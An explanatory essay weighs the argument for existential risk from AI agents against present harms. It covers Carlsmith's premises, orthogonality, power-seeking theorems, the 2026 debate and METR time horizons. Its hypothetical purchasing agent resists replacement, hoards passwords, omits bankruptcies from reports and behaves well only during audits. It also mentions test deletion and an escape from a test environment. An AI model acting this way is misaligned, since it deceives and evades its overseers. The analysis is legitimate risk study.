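# Existential risk from AI agents and superintelligence: how to judge the argument against the harms AI does now

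## The claim, its terms and the present debate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this possibility for decades before most politicians had heard of it. By December 2026, a United States senator was calling AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. The present debate is mostly about AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, and the much more capable systems that may follow them. Some people who build such systems believe that humans could permanently lose control to them, either because the systems take it or because people hand it over. Other researchers find the claim weak, and some add that it distracts from the harm AI already does.

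The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether AI agents could come to control consequential situations, such as a power grid, an army or the research that produces the next AI, so completely that humanity loses its future. The second is how much attention that possibility deserves compared with the harms AI does today. Answering yes to the first does not settle the second. A large asteroid certainly could hit the Earth, for example, yet governments spend little on preventing it. Equally, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely may still judge that the stakes justify precautions.

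### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer, with little human direction. An agent asked to book a conference venue can search for halls, write to them, compare their replies and pay the deposit, whereas a chatbot would only draft the letter. Agents run on AI models, and the most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is.

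Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A system that outdid physicists, lawyers, generals and salespeople at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every human does not, because it can only play chess. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a less demanding definition in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an AI "generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task", though they thought any definition fraught because intelligence takes many forms. The difference will matter to a legislature that wants to use the word in a statute.

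One route to superintelligence would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable systems, and those systems then do the research faster. For example, a model might devise a better training method for its successor, and the successor might improve on that method in half the time.

The magazine New Humanist traces the fear of superintelligence to two further ideas. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. A small-scale example is an agent that deletes a program's tests when a programmer tells it to make the program pass them. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to raise a share price would both do better with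 more computers, and neither could finish if someone switched it off.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, an engineer has lost control of an agent if she orders it to stop but copies of it keep working on machines she cannot reach. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as they delegate work and decisions to AI, without any revolt by the AI. For example, a ministry might let AI draft its budgets and later let it choose among the drafts. After ten years, the ministry may have no staff who can write a budget.

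An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Examples are a plague that left no survivors and a world in which people lived on, perhaps comfortably, under AI systems they could not remove by vote, strike or war. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe, and "p(doom)" is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause one.

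Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a gang uses a model to write the code that locks up a hospital's records. Present harms, also called near-term harms in public debate, are those that AI systems or their users are already causing. For example, a pensioner loses her savings to a caller who uses a clone of her grandson's voice.

### Extinction, loss of control, misuse and present harms

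Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these terms. Extinction and permanent loss of control are outcomes, misuse is a cause, and "present" describes when a harm occurs. A single event can therefore fall under several terms, and a good argument about one may not apply to the others.

Permanent loss of control need not kill anyone, but even a 2023 survey of AI experts cited by New Humanist combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in one estimate, so it doesn't show which of the two the experts feared. Misuse could kill enormous numbers of people even if the AI did exactly what its users wanted. Unlike much of the coverage, Sanger and Volz separate loss of control from misuse in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. They describe agents that break free of constraints and finish their tasks in ways nobody intended, and, as a separate worry,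 criminals or reckless governments who use AI to make deadly pathogens or get into nuclear command systems.

Mass death also does not require superintelligence. Richards and colleagues point out that a flawed and rather stupid AI in charge of a nuclear strike system could kill millions, and they think such accidents are more likely with weak systems than with brilliant ones. A failure of control can also be temporary, and one has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was both a present harm and a failure of control, but it killed nobody, and the agents had not been directed to attack the company.

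### From the 2023 statement to December 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A sitting member of Congress also signed, according to Undark, but no leader of Meta had done so.

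The statement was deliberately short. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might open the discussion. It did, but because the sentence gives no mechanism, date or probability, people with quite different fears could sign it, and critics had to guess what the signatories believed. Signing it also did not mean dropping other concerns. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in the same release that the world should deal with misinformation and malicious use as well.

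Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) guessed in a reply that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, more urgent risks should come first, and a "rogue human" with AI's help would become dangerous long before a rogue AI did. They also challenged the company leaders who had signed to shut down the data centres and hand everything over to governments if they really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody.

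A fuller reply, *Fears about AI's existential risk are overdone, says a group of experts*, appeared in *The Economist*, also in 2023. Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, wrote it with three Montreal researchers, Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie. They began with harms that don't require superintelligence: invasions of privacy, disinformation, biased decisions and mass surveillance by repressive governments. They said many of these harms come from AI's limitations rather than its powers.

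Richards and colleagues argued mainly that AI depends on people for energy, raw materials, chips, factories and networks, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. An AI that wanted to do without humanity would first need a fully automated economy, and every step towards one would give people a chance to intervene. In their longer essay they call these chances "checkpoints". They also grant there that extinction through a superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility" and that some research into it is worth paying for. But they don't think the risk should be a global priority, because regulators and researchers have limited attention and some measures conflict. For example, limits on the open release of models might hinder an autonomous AI but also protect a few large companies from competition.

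The dependence argument is serious, but it counts far more against extinction than against permanent loss of control. An AI that needs people to run the power stations has a reason to keep them alive, but that doesn't give it a reason to keep them in charge. Checkpoints only help if people notice them and are still able and willing to stop. In their other well-known objection, critics compared the case for existential risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the loss from being wrong is infinite. They objected that an infinite loss makes any probability, however tiny, seem decisive. This is a fair objection to anyone who reasons from infinite losses, but it has little force against people who think the probability is substantial. In September 2026, people with that view began to speak up from inside the AI companies.

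On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that those who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, and that both companies were gambling with other people's lives. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

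Coxon's charge was narrower than most retellings of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake, and said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* records that he told CNN today's models carry no risk of extinction; he fears systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

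A resignation is good evidence of what people in the companies believe. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he had been there only four months and still owns a stake in OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This doesn't show that the belief is true, but it does show that some of the people raising the alarm are worried about the near future, which it was reasonable to doubt in 2023.

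The warnings drew a strong reaction in Washington but little action. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reports proposals ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had four working days left before the elections. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." When a reporter asked President Trump whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction, he said he was not and that he worried about failing to "win AI".

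David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the warnings a coordinated media operation. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* gives a more mixed account, in which Coxon decided to leave on his own and then took advice from people in the AI safety community, who quickly amplified what he said. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

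The debate continued after the elections. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI. The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had said nothing about Meta itself slowing down, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. He said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

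Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to the statement reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Some coverage exaggerated the delay, such as Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), which reports that Anthropic halted development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control.

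Two days later, on 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared AI a national emergency. The declaration has no legal force, because only the president can make a binding one. In one speech he spoke of AI escaping human control and of lost jobs and harm to privacy, children's well-being and democracy. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reads the speech partly as a playbook for the 2028 presidential election. Sanders can point to public concern about both extinction and more immediate harms. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Giella also reports that midterm voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, though those votes may have had nothing to do with extinction.

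### The camps

Sanders and his allies want governments to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until safety rules exist. Amodei and Altman want companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. A looser group expects AI to spread much as earlier technologies did. Like Lazar and colleagues, they conclude from the history of those technologies that the greatest danger comes from people who use a technology to gather wealth and power. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors put present harms first and expect work on them to reduce any later danger too. Trump and those who agree with him fear losing an AI race with China more than they fear AI itself.

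Slowing AI development and stopping it are further apart than they sound. Häggström (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he had earlier compared Amodei's position to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when he thinks the only sane course is to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the 50 to 85. Other camps overlap. Sanders campaigns on present harms as well as extinction, and Amodei, who wants to go slower, still counts the months by which American companies lead Chinese ones. A person's camp is therefore a poor guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is.

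A legislator or voter who picks a side first will find reasons for it afterwards. A safer approach is to start with the argument for catastrophe, break it into steps that evidence could count against, and test each step before estimating the probability of the whole. Present harms need to be measured just as carefully before anyone weighs them against that probability. Choosing policies comes last, because a kill switch, a privacy law and a treaty with China would each address a different danger.

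## Setting out the argument in testable steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and his list has become the usual target for critics as well as the usual starting point for defenders. In simplified form it runs:

1. Highly capable AI agents become possible and affordable to build.
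2. Companies and governments have strong incentives to deploy them.
3. Some of the agents they deploy are misaligned.
4. Some misaligned agents seek power over people and resist correction.
5. Some succeed on a scale that people cannot reverse.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Anyone who accepts all six must accept the conclusion, so the dispute is about the premises. Rejecting one defeats this argument but doesn't show that AI is safe, because there are other routes to catastrophe, such as misuse, which doesn't require a misaligned agent. Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He also gave each premise a probability.

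He concentrated on power-seeking because it separates this danger from an ordinary accident. An agent that seeks power works against people trying to correct it, whereas contamination from a reactor meltdown is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the clean-up. If a faulty system doesn't seek power, the power it already has limits the harm it can do, and people can usually notice the fault and correct it.

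### One purchasing agent, six premises

Suppose a furniture maker puts an AI agent in charge of buying its materials. To count as highly capable in Carlsmith's sense, the agent needs three properties. It must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as business strategy, hacking or persuasion. It must make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And that model must be good enough to show what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at Go, plans well, but its model covers only the game. The purchasing agent's model includes the finance director, who can cut its budget or switch it off. None of these properties requires superintelligence, and Carlsmith admits that his definition includes systems that would pose little threat on their own.

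The furniture maker has good reasons to deploy the agent, because buying timber well means forecasting prices, negotiating and adjusting when a ship is late, all of which benefit from planning. Carlsmith gives this usefulness the most weight. He adds that the cheapest way to automate a job may be to train a general agent and adapt it, and that planning may emerge in a sophisticated system that nobody designed to plan. He also takes seriously the possibility that a company could instead link several narrow programs, such as one to forecast and another to draft orders, and keep a person in between. But if a rival's agent places orders in seconds, that person becomes the slowest part of the purchasing department, and the director soon raises the limit below which nobody checks orders.

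Misalignment here means only that an agent competently does something it was not intended to do. Suppose the developers trained the purchasing agent to lower the cost per chair shown in the accounts. If it buys too much timber because its forecast was wrong, it is incompetent but not misaligned. It is misaligned if it lowers the recorded cost by delaying payments to small sawmills until some go bankrupt, which the furniture maker never intended. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to one giving a bad presentation. More precisely, he claims that agents that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they met in use, will be much harder to build than agents that would seek power in such ways on some inputs but still look attractive to deploy. The purchasing agent looks very attractive because the accounts show record savings.

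In the spring the finance director decides to replace the agent with a newer model that has a different target. The agent forecasts that recorded costs would then rise, so it starts planning ways to stay in place, even though nobody gave it the goal of survival. Its plans include contracts that only it can administer, spare copies of its passwords and a quarterly report that omits the bankrupt sawmills. Carlsmith's premise also requires serious damage. He suggests a threshold of a trillion dollars across all such systems, far more than one furniture maker could lose.

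The harm in this story would have to spread much further before it became irreversible. Suppose thousands of companies, including sawmills, shipping lines, banks and power companies, depend on agents that run on copies of the same model and so have the same fault. Switching the agents off would halt deliveries of food and medicine, and the agents exploit that in their plans. If people could still switch them off and endure the disruption, the fifth premise would be false.

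Finally, suppose that people live on, fed and housed, while the agents allocate the timber, steel and electricity and no government can overrule them. Humanity would have permanently lost power over its own future, even though nobody had died. Some philosophers would not call this a catastrophe, for instance because they think wiser successors could replace humanity without loss. Carlsmith doesn't assume that people should always keep power either, but he objects to their losing it to systems that have escaped human control.

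### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) offers a thesis in answer to each of two objections to this story. The first is that an agent clever enough to outwit a finance director ought to understand that bankrupting sawmills is wrong. The second is that software that buys timber has no obvious reason to care whether it survives.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A system could be extremely skilled at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom argues that it would hold even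 if Hume was wrong, because a system might lack whatever faculty lets moral truths motivate people and still be very good at planning. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. That doesn't establish how often anyone would build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses defenders of proving that hostile AI is possible and then treating it as likely. The criticism partly applies to Bostrom, who also claims that an AI designed to count grains of sand would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. He made that engineering claim years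 before developers trained models on vast amounts of human writing. The thesis shows that an intelligent agent need not be kind, but it doesn't show that an unkind one is likely.

Instrumental convergence concerns the means an AI would use to reach its goals. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that advanced AI systems would probably have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom, who quotes the definition, thought the word "drive" was misleading. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but filing one keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

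He named five such means and expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. The purchasing agent cannot lower the cost of chairs once it stops running, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a later version with a different goal would do less to lower that cost. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources would also help.

Bostrom's list of instrumental goals has exceptions that retellings often leave out. Software that can copy itself needn't protect any particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Resources may also take more effort to acquire than they are worth, especially when equally powerful rivals already hold them. Many of these exceptions don't apply to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand easily. Such an agent could find a use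 for endless resources even if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, because it could always check the count again.

Bostrom also warned against trusting good behaviour, because an agent may serve people well only while that is the best way to reach its goal. If the purchasing agent pays the sawmills promptly only during audits, a clean audit is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the year.

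### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". They reduce it to two premises: AI may reach superintelligence, at which point humans lose control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal (orthogonality). In their view, the first premise requires general intelligence, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could presumably also question whether its goal was worth pursuing. They conclude that the argument is invalid if "intelligence" has a different sense in each premise, and that at least one premise is false if the sense is the same in both.

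One weakness in this objection is that an agent could reflect on its goal and keep it. It would have to judge the goal by some standard, and if all its standards derive from counting sand, counting sand will meet them. The ambiguity also matters less for Carlsmith's version, which he says depends very little on the word "intelligence". His premises name abilities such as hacking and persuasion. The purchasing agent must plan and negotiate better than people do, but it doesn't have to be wise. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Whether people could reverse that damage depends on what the system can do, however anyone defines intelligence.

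### How much the results on power-seeking prove

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a more serious difficulty. He agrees that power would help with many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently, as the argument for catastrophe requires. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

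Some defenders have looked to mathematics for a firmer result. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the underlying idea simply: power is the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. The power of a state *s* is

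Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward in the present state, V\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from there, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over the different sets of rewards the agent might have. A state therefore has high power if an agent could do well from it whatever its goals were.

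The theorem about shutdown relies on counting the ways an agent could rank its possible outcomes. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or move to one of three other outcomes and stay there. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and shutdown comes first in six. In the other 18, a patient agent does better by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that choices that keep more options open are best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as choices that keep fewer. They conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

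Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of subjugating humanity, and that only the conjecture connects the two. He also shows that the argument from counting options is fragile. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. By the same theorem, most arrangements of rewards now favour Dreamland. Either designers have an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would treat counting sheep as another form of shutdown, in which case the number of options never predicted much about its behaviour.

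Thorstad's most fundamental objection is that an agent's values depend on how it learned them, which the theorem doesn't take into account. He could help an old lady at a crossing, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values he places on these outcomes would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one, because he didn't get his values at random.

J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, used decision theory to reach a related conclusion. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that randomly selected desires make an agent somewhat more likely to make certain choices but don't guarantee any of them. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found a tendency to keep options open. But disempowering people might not keep the agent's options open, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

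Defenders have conceded part of this. *The Veto Variable* derives the direction of an agent's incentive from premises about its persistence, without assuming a particular distribution of goals, but grants that a direction without a size is "an incentive, not a prediction". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The theory is therefore most informative about agents that people can't safely test.

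A better reply to Thorstad comes from machine learning. Power often helps a system achieve useful results, so training that rewards those results may also reward power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that penalising visible power-seeking might teach a system to hide it. This argument connects power-seeking to training, which Turner's theorem does not do, though only experiments can show how strong the effect is.

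Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong. Many of the known failures involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Language models understand instructions much better than that. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for the right moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weak evidence about what an agent with tools and a month-long task would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming to disempower people would be very unlikely to tell them.

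### Yudkowsky and Soares against Amodei

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a much stronger claim than Carlsmith in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Carlsmith's argument requires only that some agents turn out misaligned, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect any superintelligence built with methods like today's to be misaligned and to kill everyone.

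Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces aims nobody chose. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing goals into it, so any goals that emerge are ones that happened to go with good scores. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who love sweet things and invented sweeteners without calories. They also argue that the first failure with a superintelligence would be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from disasters, but this one would leave nobody to learn from it, and every earlier test would involve a system too weak to overpower its makers. The furniture maker's auditors have the same problem on a smaller scale, because even if they study the purchasing agent for years while the directors can overrule it, they can't observe what it would do if the directors couldn't.

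If failure is irreparable, even a small chance of misalignment matters a great deal, but the permanence of a failure doesn't make misalignment more likely. To argue that misalignment is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their claim about training, which Amodei disputes.

Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers, on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings, but the warnings are severe. The essay considers models that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a person can. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei writes that if progress continues at its present rate, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.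 He also accepts the premise about incentives. Quartz takes his thesis to be that the potential rewards are too great for anyone to trust competitors to slow down.

*On The Adolescence of Technology*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces extracts in which Amodei disputes the claim that very capable AI systems will inevitably seek power. He thinks pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. They assume that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that real models are psychologically complex and take on many humanlike motives from the human writing they learn from. He finds a more moderate version of the danger plausible, in which some of the strange behaviour that training produces is coherent and persistent, and some is destructive. That would be enough to make a very capable agent dangerous. He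 also does not expect well-behaved AIs to keep the others in check, because companies train their systems in similar ways and the systems may all fail together.

Yudkowsky answered that the number of goals doesn't matter. He said that he and others use the example of a machine that makes only paperclips because the mechanics are easier to follow, and that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would produce the same result. thezvi added that power is useful for complex goals as well as simple ones, and expected the psychological complexity to fade as systems become capable enough to act optimally. Harlan Stewart, another critic, objected that Amodei asks critics for proof, when a company whose project might destroy the world should have to show that it won't. Stewart also thought it inconsistent to predict superhuman minds within years and still count on trial and error to align them.

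Several of these critics accused Amodei of attacking a position nobody holds. A reader who commented on *On The Adolescence of Technology* disagreed. The reader argued that if an agent has a hundred goals, and extra resources stop helping with some of them sooner than with others, nearly all its resources will eventually go to the goal that levels off last, so the agent will behave as if it had only that one. On this view, Amodei described the pessimists' position correctly but wrongly called single-mindedness a hidden assumption, when they had argued for it as a conclusion.

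Yudkowsky is right that an agent which makes staples as well as paperclips is no safer. People would be safer if the agent also cared about them enough to rule out some actions, as Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing banks. Neither the number of goals an agent has nor the finding that today's models are complicated shows whether it cares in this way. The commenter's reasoning also applies only to an agent that pursues its goals as far as it can. Amodei is describing current models while his critics are predicting what later ones will be like, so both could be right.

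### What evidence can decide

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into claims that researchers can gather evidence about. One such claim is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The purchasing agent would need this knowledge to behave well in an audit and badly afterwards. Evidence can settle some of the premises more fully than others.

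| Premise | What decides it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable agents become feasible | Evidence | Agents stop improving at long, consequential tasks |
| There are strong incentives to deploy them | Evidence | Narrow tools under human supervision do the same work as cheaply |
| Some are misaligned | Evidence; orthogonality shows only that it is possible | Agents keep to their developers' intentions in situations unlike their training |
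| Misaligned agents seek power and resist correction | Partly concepts, which give the direction of the incentive; evidence must give its strength | Misaligned agents accept shutdown even when resistance would serve their goals |
| Some succeed irreversibly | Evidence, most of it indirect | People can reliably detect, stop and replace the agents they depend on |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | Definitions and moral judgement | A good reason to think that humanity could lose power for good without great loss |

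The last premise is true by definition if an existential catastrophe includes any permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so the premise depends on the moral questions of what that potential is and whether people must be in charge to fulfil it.

Irreversible success is the hardest premise to test, because a full demonstration would come too late to be useful. Researchers can only test parts of it, such as whether agents can hide their actions or whether a company can still operate after switching them off. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that results from weak systems don't carry over to a superintelligence. They may be largely right, but if misbehaviour by today's agents is evidence for the danger, good behaviour has to be at least some evidence against it.

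## Can AI agents do consequential work without people?

Carlsmith's first premise is the easiest to test, because researchers can give an agent a task, leave it alone and check the result. No single test covers everything he meant by a highly capable agent. The best-known one measures only the length of the technical tasks an agent can finish by itself.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To set each task's length, METR hires people who work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish the task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times,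 and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test has more than a hundred tasks, and a computer can score the results.

METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from two to four. It has the form

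p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. If we take β to be 1 for simplicity, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The odds are then even at 137 minutes and 1 to 2 at 274 minutes, a success rate of 33 per cent. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which requires tasks a quarter as long, about 34 minutes. An employer who can accept one failure in five would therefore need to limit this agent to tasks of about half an hour, although its 50 per cent horizon is over two hours.

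The figure measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could therefore find that an agent does one job reliably but never produces an acceptable result on another that looks just as long.

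### From GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5 a 50 per cent horizon of 214 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes. In early March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, according to *When AI builds itself* (2026) by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and put its horizon at 16 hours or more.

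These numbers are much less precise than they look. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A reader pointed out there that the model had completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16, so length is evidently only a rough guide to difficulty.

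When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Mythos Preview fails too few. METR can tell that Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5, but not whether its true figure is 16 hours or 40.

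By August METR's log still had no newer entry. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has since been measured, but only on tasks it does without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This figure and Mythos Preview's 16 hours measure different abilities, so the gap between them does not show that AI has gone backwards. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that this kind of horizon would not reach about 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

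### Why a 16-hour horizon is not a two-day job

METR says a 16-hour horizon is not equivalent to two days of a professional's work. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and somebody who already knows it would often be much faster. The tasks are also unusually clean, with complete instructions and answers that a computer can mark. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check.

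The furniture maker's purchasing agent would have to deal with a sawmill owner who changes his mind, a forgotten promise from last year and a director who can't quite say what she wants. The director can learn little about how it would handle any of this from METR's software tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different levels, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

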